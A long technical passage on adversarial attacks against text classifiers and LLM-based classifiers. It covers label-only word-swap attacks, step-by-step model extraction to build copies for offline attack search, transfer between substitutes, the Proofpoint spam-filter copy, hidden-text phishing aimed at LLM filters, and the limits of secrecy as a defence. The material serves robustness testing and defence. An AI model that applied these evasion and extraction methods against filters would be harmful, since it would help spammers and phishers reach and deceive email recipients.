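| Genetic | Labels | 78% / 86% / 88% | 39.3% / 35.1% / 29.0% |
| TextHoaxer | Labels | 78% / 86% / 88% | 25.4% / 18.1% / 17.7% |
| LeapAttack | Labels | 78% / 86% / 88% | 31.8% / 18.9% / 15.8% |
| HQA-Attack | Labels | 78% / 86% / 88% | 33.7% / 19.6% / 14.9% |
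| LBA | Labels | 78% / 86% / 88% | 14.3% / 13.7% / 12.7% |

The label-only attacks have identical success rates because they all use the same random start. An attack succeeds if this start finds a text that fools the classifier, and the rest of the search only brings that text closer to the original. LBA's only advantage is therefore that it changes the original less. With 100 queries, it changed about six words in an average story, while the genetic attack changed about 17. With 300 queries, HQA-Attack nearly matched LBA, changing 14.9% of the words compared with LBA's 12.7%, and the two had the same average similarity to the original, 0.865.

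Combining figures from different papers can mislead. Liu and colleagues found that LeapAttack changed 16.1% of the words with 1,000 queries, but Guo and colleagues measured 15.8% with only 300.

### Why labels appear to beat scores

The much higher success rate of the label-only attacks shows that TextFooler and TextBugger, which use scores, work poorly with small query budgets. It doesn't show that having less information helps, because an attacker who sees scores can also run label-only attacks.

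TextFooler uses roughly 44 queries to rank the words of an average AG News story and another 33 for each word it changes. It can therefore change fewer than two words with 100 queries and about eight with 300, but it typically needs to change nine or ten. The random start skips the ranking and changes another word with every query, so it can garble a third of the story before TextFooler has made its first change.

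With 300 queries against a convolutional network, a weaker target, TextFooler caught up with the label-only attacks, succeeding on 89% of AG News texts compared with their 88%. Against a recurrent network, it still trailed, with 75% compared with 88%.

The attacks also differ in how much they may change a text. TextFooler normally rejects any substitute that makes the text too dissimilar from the original, though Guo and colleagues don't state their thresholds. The random start checks only that each synonym is the same part of speech as the word it replaces, and the attack counts as a success however many words remain changed. With 100 queries, TextFooler's successful texts had an average similarity of 0.96 to the originals, compared with 0.67 for the genetic attack and 0.85 for LBA. GPT-4o rated most label-only texts as keeping their topic but reading badly.

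Zhu and colleagues' results show how much the definition of a successful attack matters. They also allowed 100 queries against BERT on AG News, but counted an attack as successful only if it changed less than 10% of the words, which is at most four in an average story.

| Label-only attack | Success with no limit on changes (Guo and colleagues) | Success with under 10% of words changed (Zhu and colleagues) |
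|---|---|---|
| Genetic | 78% | 12.7% |
| TextHoaxer | 78% | 9.8% |
| LeapAttack | 78% | 13.7% |
| TextHacker | not tested | 12.9% |
| LimeAttack | not tested | 14.6% |

The two studies used different samples and possibly different BERT classifiers, but these differences are unlikely to explain a drop from 78% to between 10% and 14%. Most of the successes at this budget must come from texts with many changed words. Under the limit, the label-only attacks do about as well as TextFooler did with 100 queries, when it succeeded on 16% of texts and changed an average of 6.3% of the words. Zhu and colleagues did not include LBA in their comparison, but it changed an average of 14.3% of the words, so many of its texts would also have exceeded the limit.

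Differing constraints therefore explain most of the gap when the attacker has to keep the text close to the original. If clumsy wording is acceptable, the gap is real. An attacker can then get most news stories misclassified with 100 queries and no scores, so hiding scores does little to stop that attacker. A tester should run a label-only attack even on a classifier that returns scores, and repeat it under several limits on how many words can change.

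### Language models as classifiers

Guo and colleagues also attacked three language models that classified reviews by generating an answer: Llama 2 and Vicuna, both from 2023, and a GPT-4o model from 2025. With 200 queries per Yelp review, the label-only attacks succeeded on 63% of texts against Llama 2, 75% against Vicuna and 51% against GPT-4o, compared with 97% against BERT. In the texts that fooled GPT-4o, LBA changed 22% of the words, compared with 8% for BERT. The three other attacks changed 31% to 35% of the words to fool GPT-4o.

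The advantage over BERT was smaller on single sentences from film reviews, where each attack had 50 queries. Success rates were 90% for Llama 2, 97% for Vicuna and 72% for GPT-4o, against 91% for BERT. The output of Llama 2 and Vicuna was slightly random, so a text near the boundary could get the wrong label once and the right label the next time. A tester should therefore resubmit successful texts before counting them.

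With the stricter limit of 10% of words changed, Zhu and colleagues' attack succeeded less often against some language models, but not all. On 100 film-review sentences, with 100 queries each, it fooled the GPT-3.5 model behind ChatGPT 25% of the time and an older GPT-3 model 61% of the time. Zhu and colleagues suggest that models that are more accurate on unaltered text resist attacks better. Their results for five models broadly fit this, although GPT-3 was slightly more accurate than DeBERTa, a much smaller model that the attack fooled only 52% of the time. Both studies tested language models only on sentiment, and fooling them on news stories would probably take more changes.

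## Building a copy from the classifier's answers

Most of the query attacks described so far start again with every new text. An attacker who wants to disguise 500 stories has to pay for 500 searches, and each search sends the target dozens of near-identical versions of one story. With extraction, the attacker does most of the querying in advance and then works on a copy:

1. Choose texts to submit, such as news stories from a public archive.
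2. Submit them to the target and record its labels, or its confidences if it returns them.
3. Train a model on these texts, treating the target's answers as correct.
4. Search for an adversarial text on this copy, using its gradients or any other method, for as long as necessary.
5. Submit only the finished text to the target.

The attack works if text that fools the copy also fools the target. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) traces the idea of copying a model to 2016, when Tramèr and colleagues closely copied linear models, decision trees and small neural networks with a moderate number of queries. A year later, Papernot and colleagues used copies of image classifiers to find adversarial examples that also fooled the originals.

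### Copying the invented classifier

The invented classifier is easy to copy if it returns confidences, because the attacker can convert a confidence p back into a total:

s = ln(p / (1 − p)).

An empty headline gets a confidence of 0.119, which corresponds to a total of −2.0, the bias. The one-word headline "profit" gets 0.354, which corresponds to a total of −0.6, so the weight of "profit" is 1.4. The attacker finds the weights of the other three words and the four substitutes with seven more one-word headlines. After these nine queries, the attacker can plan the three swaps without querying the target again.

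The search with scores needed only eight queries for this headline, so building a copy saves no queries at first. A second headline with the same words would take another search, but an attacker with the copy would only have to submit the disguised headline. The number of queries needed to build the copy depends on how many words it has to cover, not on how many headlines the attacker wants to disguise.

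If the target returns only labels, it returns "not business" for all nine of these texts. The attacker then has to submit longer headlines and fit the weights to the labels, which gives only approximate values. *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries* (2026), which tests copies of logistic regression models, reports that the error of a copy trained on labels is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of queries, so halving the error would take four times as many queries.

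### Accuracy and agreement

A copy's accuracy is the share of texts it labels with their true topic. Its agreement with the target, which many papers call fidelity, is the share of texts that both models label the same way, right or wrong. According to *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019), attackers who want to steal a service aim for accuracy, while those preparing another attack, such as fooling the target, need agreement.

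The accuracy of a target and its copy doesn't determine how often they agree. If the target is 94.5% accurate and the copy 90.5%, they could agree on anywhere from 85% to 96% of texts, depending on how far their errors overlap. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks that exploit model explanations, warns that a copy can have high accuracy but low agreement with its target, and recommends plotting agreement against the number of queries.

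Even a copy that agrees with the target on ordinary texts can mislead the attacker. Suppose that "profit" and "shares" always appeared together in the headlines submitted to the invented classifier. The attacker could learn from the answers that the two words together add 3.0, but not how much each contributes. Training might give "profit" a weight of 2.3 and "shares" 0.7, with all other weights correct. On this copy, replacing "profit" with "earnings" and "bank" with "lender" lowers the headline's total from 2.4 to −0.1. On the target, the same swaps leave a total of 0.8, so the label is still "business". The attack can't succeed on the target without also replacing "shares" with "stock", but the attacker would see no reason to make that swap because the two words have the same weight on the copy.

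*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which examines when open language models can explain closed ones, found that two models that make the same predictions do not necessarily rely on the same parts of the input. Attackers can reduce this mismatch by choosing informative queries, such as headlines with "profit" but not "shares". A common method is to train a first copy, submit the texts it is least certain about to the classifier, and train the copy again on the answers.

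Training rarely produces an exact copy. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019) attributes this to randomness in training, including small variations in how graphics processors calculate. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a study in which the attacker had the target's training data and settings, yet the copy agreed with the target at most 93.4% of the time. The 2019 paper also recovered a network's function directly, somewhat like the nine-query attack on the invented classifier. That copy agreed with its target on every test example and every transferred adversarial example.

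### A copy of a news classifier

He, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!*, carried out all five steps against BERT classifiers, which were standard at the time. Their AG News target was 94.5% accurate. Because a real attacker would probably not have the training data, they queried the target with unrelated articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and trained another BERT model on the confidences it returned. They repeated the test with Amazon product reviews.

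| Queries (approximate) | Copy's accuracy, news articles | Copy's accuracy, product reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 11,200 | 89.1% | 86.6% |
| 56,000 | 89.8% | 87.3% |
| 112,000 | 90.5% | 88.6% |
| 560,000 | 92.3% | 91.3% |

An attacker could build a fairly close copy without the original stories or many queries. At the time, 112,000 queries would have cost an estimated $112 from Google or $336 from IBM. The smallest copy in the table would have cost about $11 at Google's rate.

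Product reviews worked surprisingly well, perhaps because they share much of their vocabulary with the news. *Killing One Bird with Two Stones* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up study by some of the same researchers, reported that 72% of the words in the AG News test stories also occurred in the news articles used as queries, and 68% in the reviews.

Copying was harder when the target sorted blog posts into ten topics. The target's accuracy was 97.1%. With about 710 queries, He and colleagues' copy reached 36.8% when the queries were reviews and 18.0% when they were news articles. With about 7,100 queries, it reached 88.2% and 83.1%.

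To find adversarial texts, He and colleagues used the copy's gradients to pick the most influential words in each story, then put typos in those words. They inserted, deleted or swapped letters, imitated keyboard slips, or used misspellings based on pronunciation, such as "agg" for "egg". They also ran three older attacks on the copy and submitted all the resulting texts to the target.

| Attack run on the copy | Target's error rate, copy from 112,000 queries | Target's error rate, copy from 560,000 queries |
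|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 16.1% | 24.7% |
| TextFooler | 18.5% | 24.9% |
| DeepWordBug | 25.6% | 35.3% |
| Typos in the most influential words | 47.5% | 53.6% |

He et al. attribute their typo attack's lead over the other attacks to its use of gradients. The comparison can't confirm this, because the attacks also differ in what kinds of changes they make and when they stop. TextFooler, for example, usually produces texts just past the copy's decision boundary, so a small difference between the copy and the target is enough to make them fail on the target.

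#### How many typos would have worked anyway

The 47.5% is the target's error rate on the altered stories, so it includes any errors that would have occurred without the copy. The target already misclassified 5.5% of unaltered stories. Typos in randomly chosen words would have added errors too, but He and colleagues didn't test how many.

When Jin and colleagues swapped random words in AG News stories, BERT's error rate was about 19%. If random typos did similar damage, the copy would account for about 28 points of the 47.5%. This estimate is rough because a typo can damage a text more than a synonym does, and the damage also depends on the number of changes.

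The results with more queries are better evidence that the copy helped, because the typo method stayed the same but the target's error rate rose by 6.1 points when a better copy chose the words. A tester can measure the copy's contribution by comparing the attack with two others that use the same number and kinds of typos, one in random words and one in words chosen by a model that has never seen the target's answers. The second comparison shows how much the attacker gained by querying the target.

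### Why the same text fools both models

A copy trained on the target's answers also learns the target's mistakes. If the target labels stories about computer sales "business" when they belong to science and technology, the copy learns to do the same. An attacker who finds a text that exploits this mistake in the copy can expect it to work on the target.

The two models often share more than those answers. Chen and colleagues point out that the owner and the attacker can start from the same public BERT model, so that only the final layer begins with random values. Most of the information about words in both classifiers then comes from BERT. If BERT represents the misspelling "proift" badly, both are likely to make errors on text that contains it. In He and colleagues' tests, attacks built on the copy worked less often when the target had a different architecture, but some still worked.

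A substitute can share the classifier's weaknesses just because it was trained on similar data. Any model trained on news will learn that "profit" suggests business, so removing the word will weaken the evidence for that topic in all such models. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) found that even very different models can share weaknesses. In eight tests against language models that classify network traffic, adversarial inputs transferred at an average rate of 50.5% from substitutes based on logistic regression and 50.1% from those based on decision trees. Network traffic isn't text about a topic, but the result suggests that a substitute doesn't have to resemble a language model to be useful against one.

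#### Substitutes without a single query

If shared data is enough, an attacker may not need the target's answers. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEP-Attack*, attacked a BERT classifier of AG News using four other AG News classifiers, none of which they had trained on its answers. The team, which includes several of the researchers behind HQA-Attack, tried to find texts that would fool many models at once:

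1. The attack combines the four substitutes in four different mixtures, each giving more weight to some models than to others, and computes each text's average margin on a mixture.
2. It ranks words by deletion and replaces them with damaging synonyms until the text is further from the original than the rules allow.
3. It restores the least useful replacements until the text is back within the limit. It repeats these last two steps ten times for each mixture.
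4. From the resulting 40 candidates, it picks the ten whose close variants also give low margins, and submits those to the target.

At least one of the ten texts fooled BERT for 58.8% of stories. The best of six direct attacks succeeded on 40.5%, although it could make 100 queries per story. HQA-Attack succeeded on 33.0%, far below the 78% that Guo and colleagues measured with the same query limit. The difference is probably because Liu and colleagues limited how much each text could change.

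Exceeding the limit and then restoring words seems to matter most. When Liu and colleagues let the text stray less in the second step, the success rate fell to 50.2%. Using random mixtures or leaving out the final selection lowered the success rate by less than two points. Running TextFooler on the four substitutes and submitting the results worked on only 12.7% of stories.

These results probably overstate how well the attack works, because AG News is public and the substitutes and the target could learn from the same stories. An attacker may not have such similar training data for a company's own topic categories. However, Liu and colleagues got good results on commercial sentiment classifiers without access to their training data. With ten submissions per review, they fooled Google's service 75.3% of the time and Alibaba's 64.1%. The best direct attacks fooled them 37.1% and 59.8% of the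 time, respectively, with 100 queries.

### Copying language models used as classifiers

A language model used as a classifier may return a label that isn't on the owner's list, such as "happy" when the permitted label is "joy". Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) designed an attack for this case in *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*. They collected the target's answers to only 50 texts, turned each text and its label into vectors, and sorted the results into three clusters. They then trained a small model on these texts to predict the cluster, which roughly corresponded to a group of related labels.

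For each text they wanted to disguise, they found the cluster furthest from it in meaning and replaced words to push the small model's prediction towards that cluster. They stopped when the prediction changed or when similarity to the original fell to 0.94. Aiming for a distant cluster helps because the target may still give the old label to a text that has only just crossed the copy's boundary.

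The attack was tested on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, using tweets sorted into six emotions and film reviews sorted into five grades from very negative to very positive. A single submission per text changed the label in 32.0% to 50.8% of cases, and up to five submissions changed it in 56.1% to 80.7%. The best direct attack changed the label in 55.6% to 66.8% of cases, with an average of 12 to 17 queries per text.

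The count of one submission excludes the 50 queries used for training, which are a significant addition for an attacker disguising only one text but negligible when spread over thousands. The tasks are also easier to attack than news topic classification, because moving a review from "negative" to "very negative" counts as a success, while a business story has to be classified under a different topic.

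Wang and colleagues tested whether the target's answers helped by replacing their copy of the GPT models with Claude, a ready-made language model from Anthropic. The attack did much worse. The synonyms therefore probably wouldn't have worked as well without the copy, though a test with random swaps would have been more direct.

SEP-Attack, which also does not train on the target model's answers, succeeded on 38.7% of AG News stories against Llama 3, 41.6% against Mistral and 32.3% against GPT-3.5, all language models from 2024 or earlier. It succeeded on 64% to 73% of Yelp reviews against the same models.

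More recent language models can also be copied for narrow tasks. In *JudgeStealer*, Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026) copied models that grade written answers, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The attacker sees only the grades and can make about 300 or 2,000 queries. The method prioritizes answers that differ from those already submitted, that the current copy grades with low confidence, or that may expose a bias in the judge. It also saves queries by using the grades of single answers to infer which of two the judge would choose. The best copies reached 73.3% accuracy for grades and 87.0% for choices between two answers. Like topic classification, grading assigns a text one of a few labels, so using a large model may not protect a topic classifier from being copied.

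### The Proofpoint case

The best-documented copy of a deployed text filter is a copy of the spam filter from Proofpoint, an email security company. The filter scores text much as a topic classifier does. Will Pearce and Nick Landers presented an attack on the scoring system at the DerbyCon security conference in 2019. *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (2019), the text that accompanies their published code, describes collecting emails with Proofpoint's scores and training a "copy-cat" model on them.

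The scores had reached outsiders through bounced emails. Proofpoint's product writes details of its spam score into a header, a part of an email that readers don't normally see. If someone writes to a nonexistent address at a company that uses the product, the company's own mail server may accept the message from Proofpoint and then return it to the sender with a notice that delivery failed. The returned message can still contain the header. An attacker could therefore send texts to invented addresses at the company and read the scores in the returned messages.

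MITRE, an organisation that maintains a public catalogue of security flaws, published the case on 30 March 2020 as CVE-2019-20634. The entry covers versions of Proofpoint Email Protection up to 8 September 2019 and rates the severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10. According to the entry, an attacker could learn from the copy how to write emails that receive better scores, in order to deliver malicious mail. AVID's *ProofPoint Evasion* (2023), an entry in a database of AI vulnerabilities, reports that the researchers' crafted emails went undetected, but the MITRE entry supports only the claim about better scores.

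Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) accepted that all versions of the product were affected, but disputed how useful the copy would be:

- The copied score was an interim result, which the product did not use directly to block spam.
- Proofpoint updated its spam rules every five minutes.
- Most customers also used a second engine, which updated its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient.
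- The copied engine detected only spam, and other parts of the system looked for viruses and malware.

The second engine is Proofpoint's strongest point, because scores returned from invented addresses reveal little about a model that adapts to a particular employee's mail. But this doesn't protect customers who used only the first engine, and Proofpoint says only that "the vast majority" used both.

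The other points are less decisive. An email with a better interim score may still fail later checks, but it has one fewer obstacle. Frequent updates make a copy go out of date, but how fast depends on how much each update changes. If most word weights stay the same from week to week, the copy keeps most of its value. Neither Proofpoint nor the researchers published a test of how long the copy remained useful.

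Proofpoint recommended that customers check whether a recipient exists before passing a message on, which prevents the revealing replies. Customers could also remove the score header, which the company said would not make the product less effective. Other systems may leak scores in similar ways. *Zen and the Art of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), a slide deck by Pearce and Giorgio Severi from a talk for security testers, lists email headers and unexplained numbers in network traffic as places to look for a model's output. The owner of a topic classifier should check the same places before assuming that attackers can see only labels.

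### When a copy beats direct search

Pearce and Severi recommend extraction "all the time" because a local copy gives the attacker more options, but they describe evasion on the target as more direct. The number of texts the attacker has mainly determines which approach takes fewer queries. TextFooler used an average of 357 queries per AG News story against BERT. The copy that He and colleagues built took 112,000 queries, plus one for each finished story, so it takes fewer queries in total once the attacker has more than about 315 stories.

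That comparison leaves out the success rates. TextFooler made BERT misclassify about 87% of the stories it tried, while the target misclassified only 47.5% of the stories altered using the copy. The copy needs fewer queries per success once the attacker targets more than about 580 stories. This estimate combines two studies with different rules, so only its order of magnitude is meaningful. A copy built with fewer queries would reach that point sooner if its texts transferred nearly as well, but He and colleagues measured transfer on AG News only for copies built with at least 112,000 queries.

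A copy can also be worth building for fewer texts if the attacker has time to prepare but will get few attempts later. Someone posting during a live event may have only one or two attempts before the post becomes irrelevant. They can collect the classifier's answers weeks earlier, search offline for wording that fools the copy, and save their few submissions for the finished text. This works only if the classifier hasn't changed much in the meantime.

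Building a copy may also be harder for the owner to notice. A direct search on one story sends a series of almost identical texts, whereas building a copy can involve thousands of unrelated news articles. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) notes that each of these queries may look plausible and that a suspicious pattern appears only across many of them. An attacker whose direct search would attract attention may therefore prefer to build a copy, even if it takes more queries in total.

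Direct search is usually better for a single text when the target allows a few hundred queries, because it uses the target's actual answers and can continue until it succeeds. An attacker can also combine the two methods by first submitting the best text found using the copy, then searching on the target only if that text fails. If about half the texts transfer, only about half the stories need a direct search.

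## Keeping the model's details secret

An owner who publishes nothing about a classifier forces attackers to query it, build a substitute or guess. How much secrecy hinders them depends on which details the owner withholds, since different attacks need different details.

### What each withheld detail prevents

| Withheld detail | What the attacker can no longer do | What still works |
|---|---|---|
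| Weights | Compute the target's gradients or test texts on it offline | Searching with queries, or on a copy |
| Architecture | Build a copy of the same type and size | A copy of another type, which transfers less well |
| Base model | Start the copy from the same pretrained weights | Copies started from several popular models |
| Training data | Train a close substitute without queries | Training on similar public texts, or on the target's answers |
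| Category definitions | Tell in advance which stories are borderline | Submitting examples and reading the labels |
| Threshold | Know offline when to stop changing words | Changing more words than necessary, or submitting the text |
| The filter's existence | Know that there is anything to evade | Noticing that messages go missing, or disguising every message as a precaution |

Withholding the weights helps more than withholding any other detail, because an attacker without them has to query the target model to test each candidate text, and the owner can count those queries.

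Hiding the threshold helps much less. An attacker who knows all the word weights of the invented classifier but not its bias, which here acts as the threshold, can still rank the swaps by how much each one lowers the total. They don't know that three swaps are enough, but they could make all four to be safe, which changes 57% of the words instead of 43%, or submit the version with three and read the label.

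Category definitions are hard to hide from anyone who can submit texts. To find out whether a story about a lottery counts as gambling, an attacker can submit one and check the result. A filter's existence stays secret only if nobody can see what it does. A filter that drops web pages from a model's training data can stay hidden this way, but a spammer soon discovers a mail filter by sending messages to their own account.

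### Kerckhoffs's principle

The main argument against relying on secrecy comes from cryptography. In 1883, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) applies this principle to machine learning. It allows a defender to keep a small amount of information secret, generally provided that the defender can easily replace the secret if it leaks and that attackers can't extract any information about it by querying the system. The paper's example of a bad secret is a fixed random vector that a defence adds to the model's output, because an attacker can recover it by comparing the output they see with the one they expected.

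A classifier's errors are hard to keep secret and hard to replace. If the invented classifier returns confidences, an attacker can work out every weight that matters for the headline with nine queries, and even a label alone reveals a little. A new cipher key has nothing in common with the old one, but a retrained classifier learns from much the same texts, often starting from the same base model, and repeats many of the old classifier's mistakes.

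Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a design should stay secure even if its details become known, but the owner doesn't have to publish them. An owner can accept this and still argue that secrecy makes attacks harder and delays them, which may be enough if an attacker gains little from each misfiled text. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a survey, gave early support to this argument. It reported that text attacks were much less effective on models other than the one they were built for, and later experiments measured the drop in effectiveness.

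### When the attacker picks the wrong architecture

He and colleagues repeated their typo attack on AG News with copies whose architecture differed from the target's, again using about 112,000 queries to build each copy.

| Target classifier | Copy | Target's error rate on the altered stories |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | BERT-base | 47.5% |
| BERT-base | BERT-large | 37.2% |
| BERT-large | BERT-large | 59.3% |
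| BERT-large | BERT-base | 42.7% |
| RoBERTa-base | BERT-base | 36.4% |
| RoBERTa-large | BERT-base | 27.7% |
| XLNet-base | BERT-base | 34.4% |
| XLNet-large | BERT-base | 32.7% |

When the target was BERT-base, 47.5% of the adversarial texts transferred from a BERT-base copy and 37.2% from a BERT-large copy. Guessing the wrong model therefore reduced the attacker's successes by about a fifth. The part of the success rate due to the copy probably fell by a larger share. If random changes alone cause a 19% error rate, as roughly estimated earlier, that part fell from about 28 percentage points to 18.

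The attacker would not have noticed the problem by measuring accuracy, since the BERT-large copy was 90.7% accurate and the BERT-base copy 90.5%. The experiment also can't show whether size or pretrained weights mattered, because BERT-large and BERT-base differ in both. RoBERTa and XLNet are other pretrained language models, and the attack did worst against the larger RoBERTa. That could be due to the mismatch or to RoBERTa's own resistance to typos. A test with a RoBERTa copy would have distinguished the two, but He and colleagues didn't run one.

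An attacker who doesn't know the architecture can reduce this loss without sending more queries. They can train BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet copies on the same 112,000 answers from the target, then look for texts that fool all three. This takes only extra computing time. Hiding the architecture therefore makes each attempt less likely to succeed, but it adds little to the resources the attack needs.

### Substitutes that never query the target

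Secrecy should protect the owner best against attackers who can't collect the classifier's answers. In *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020) tested this with 63 models trained on AG News. They attacked each model with PWWS, took 500 altered stories that fooled it, and counted how many also fooled each of the others. The table gives averages for some of the model types, with BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT grouped as the BERT family.

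| Stories altered to fool | Recurrent (LSTM) models fooled | Convolutional models fooled | BERT family fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent (LSTM) models | 44.8% | 35.3% | 19.0% |
| Convolutional models | 34.3% | 44.2% | 16.9% |
| BERT family | 35.7% | 34.8% | 39.6% |

An attacker who uses an older type of substitute model has much less success against a BERT-type classifier, but an attacker whose substitute is also based on BERT recovers most of the difference. Since BERT and similar models are free to download, keeping the model type secret mainly stops attackers who choose a poor substitute.

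Yuan and colleagues compared pairs of models that differed in one respect with pairs that differed only in their random starting values. A different tokenization (whether the model reads characters, parts of words or whole words) lowered transfer the most, by an average of 28.6 percentage points. A different architecture lowered it by 19.7 points, different word embeddings by 8.5 and a different number of layers by 6.6. The order was the same for texts from a genetic attack, but the drops were only 1.3 to 3.0 points. Those texts may still have transferred poorly, because transfer can't drop much if it is already low between near-identical models.

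They then reduced the attack to a list of word swaps. For every permitted swap in the training stories, they measured how far it moved the scores of six combined models away from the correct topic, and averaged the effect for each topic. To disguise a new story, an attacker looks up its topic and makes the swaps with the largest averages, changing up to 30% of the words. A simpler list, based only on word counts, contained substitutes that were less typical of the story's topic and more typical of others.

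| Method | Mean queries, all models | Success, average over 63 models | Success against BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps chosen from word counts | 0 | 39.6% | 19.7% |
| Swaps chosen with six substitutes | 0 | 69.0% | 33.0% |
| PWWS on the target itself | 176 | 69.1% | 33.2% |
| Genetic attack on the target itself | 381 | 82.4% | 65.5% |

The list made with substitutes did as well as a direct PWWS attack that could query the target. But some of its swaps are inaccurate, such as "Chairman Bush" for "President Bush" in a story that fooled all 63 models, so the success rates would fall if the text had to stay accurate. In 2026, SEP-Attack did better than direct attacks, also using substitutes that had no access to the target's outputs.

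But in both studies the substitutes were trained on the same public stories as the targets, and even building Yuan and colleagues' word-count list requires stories sorted into the right topics. Attackers can't rely on public stories when a company's data is private and its categories are unusual.

An attacker could use similar public data instead. Hossam and colleagues argue that restaurant reviews can stand in for film reviews because the language is much the same apart from the subject. That reasoning works for sentiment but is weaker for topics, because a topic label depends on what the text is about. Training a model on restaurant reviews wouldn't teach it which words separate business news from sport. Keeping the training data private therefore probably protects a topic classifier more than these experiments suggest, provided that attackers can't train on the classifier's answers instead.

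### Secrets that the owner can replace

In *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018), Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy proposed a defence in which the algorithm is public and only a key is secret. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) describes a later version for images, which uses the key to scramble each input before the model processes it. The owner can replace the key by retraining the model. *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings* (2023) acknowledges that the earlier key-based defence is difficult to train on large data sets and that carefully designed attacks can bypass it.

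A key that only hides the model's internal calculations doesn't stop attacks that use queries. Suppose the owner of the invented classifier secretly replaces every word with a code number before adding up the weights. An attacker who has the weights but not the code can't tell which weight belongs to "profit". But the headline still gets the same label and a confidence of 0.917, so an attacker with query access can search as before.

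#### Frequent retraining

Retraining replaces the model's weights, but much of what an attacker has learned still applies to the new version. Yuan and colleagues trained each type of model twice with different random starting values. For several of the word-based networks, 53% to 69% of the texts that fooled one version also fooled the other. An attacker with 100 stored texts could submit each once after the update and keep the ones that still work.

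Adversarial texts made before an update are more likely to keep working if their scores are well past the decision boundary. In the invented classifier, the disguised headline with three swaps has a total of −0.1. If retraining raises the weight of "stock" from 0.7 to 0.9, the total becomes 0.1 and the label returns to "business". The version with all four swaps goes from −0.4 to −0.2 and still fools the classifier. An attacker who expects an update can make an extra swap in advance.

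A bigger change to the model stops more of the old adversarial texts from working. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, switching from a recurrent or convolutional network to a BERT-type model would have left only 17% to 19% of them effective. Each switch takes more effort than routine retraining, and the owner will run out of good alternative models.

Every new version also needs testing, and it may change the labels of ordinary texts. Two versions that are both 94.5% accurate could still disagree on up to 11% of stories. Someone whose story moved from the right topic to a wrong one would not know why.

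#### A separate model for each user

If every user has a different classifier, a spammer can learn less about other people's filters from their own account. *Sitatapatra* (2019) describes a defence for image classifiers that builds a different key into each system so that an adversarial image found on one doesn't transfer to the rest. The paper acknowledges that an attacker who can observe a protected system's inputs and outputs can still attack that system, and that individual keys are impractical for mass-market products that sell for a few dollars.

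For text, the models could differ because they learn from each user's mail, as Proofpoint said its second engine did. The owner then has to maintain many models, each with little data of its own, and can't inspect them all. An attacker can also look for weaknesses that the models share because they started from the same base.

#### A random choice among several models

The owner can also keep several models and choose one at random for each text. This choice can be a legitimate secret under Carlini and colleagues' conditions, because an attacker who knows how the system chooses still doesn't know which model will classify the next text.

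If the owner has five models and an adversarial text fools two of them, it has a 40% chance of success. If the attacker can submit it three times, the chance that at least one attempt works is

1 − 0.6³ ≈ 0.78.

The owner can prevent this by always sending the same text to the same model, but the attacker can then change an unimportant word so that the text may go to a different model.

Choosing among models at random helps only if the models make different mistakes. A service that chose at random among Yuan and colleagues' 63 models would have misclassified about 69% of the stories altered with their list of swaps, the average over all the models. Mixing models that read whole words with models that read characters should work better than mixing models of different sizes. Of the adversarial texts made to fool word-based models with randomly initialised embeddings, 21% fooled character-based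 models and 46% fooled other models of the same kind.

Each text still goes through only one model, so the computation per text barely changes. However, the owner has to train, test and store all the models, and accuracy falls to their average instead of matching the best one. If a model is chosen anew each time, identical posts can also get different labels.

### Attackers who can only guess

An attacker who has never seen the classifier's output can still guess how it works. Cisco Talos' *Too salty to handle*, which analyses email up to September 2025, describes attackers who guess that a filter looks for certain keywords and add harmless text that the filter processes but the recipient of the phishing email doesn't see.

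Whether adding neutral words changes the label depends on details the attacker doesn't know. The invented classifier adds up the weights, so neutral words don't affect it, but they would affect a classifier that averaged the weights. The headline's seven words have a total weight of 4.4, or 0.63 per word. Suppose the label changes when the average falls below 0.40. Adding "rain due later this week" lowers the average to 0.37, so the classifier no longer labels the headline as business news.

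In May 2026, the email security company Sublime Security described two phishing emails of this kind. One imitated a cloud storage notice and contained hidden text from an Adidas newsletter, and the other imitated a health insurance message and contained part of a romance novel. Bertiger and Wescott report in *Prompt injection attacks don't look like what you're seeing in social media* that Sublime's system caught both. They think hidden text could change a verdict if it is rich enough and the other warning signs are weak. Wescott told IT Brew that he had seen a few dozen different cases in one week, but "we did not see it work".

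That is only weak evidence that the method fails. Sublime sells the filter, and a company learns more easily about the mails it catches than about those it misses. Talos calls the effect of hidden text on email defences underexplored. In its demonstration, a short hidden passage changed the description of a phishing mail by GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, from "Request Action" to "Schedule Meeting". The test used a single model that read raw email code, while a complete filter would also check the sender and the links.

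Attackers evidently think guessing is worthwhile. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters seen in over a million* (2026) reports more than a million phishing mails with hidden text since April, all from a campaign offering rewards and gift cards. Barracuda gives no success rate, but even one success in a thousand would put 1,000 of those mails into inboxes. Language models can write different filler for every mail at almost no cost. Microsoft's *ASCII smuggling* (2026) describes finance-themed phishing that used invisible characters to evade filters, and reports a sharp rise in detections on 9 February 2026.

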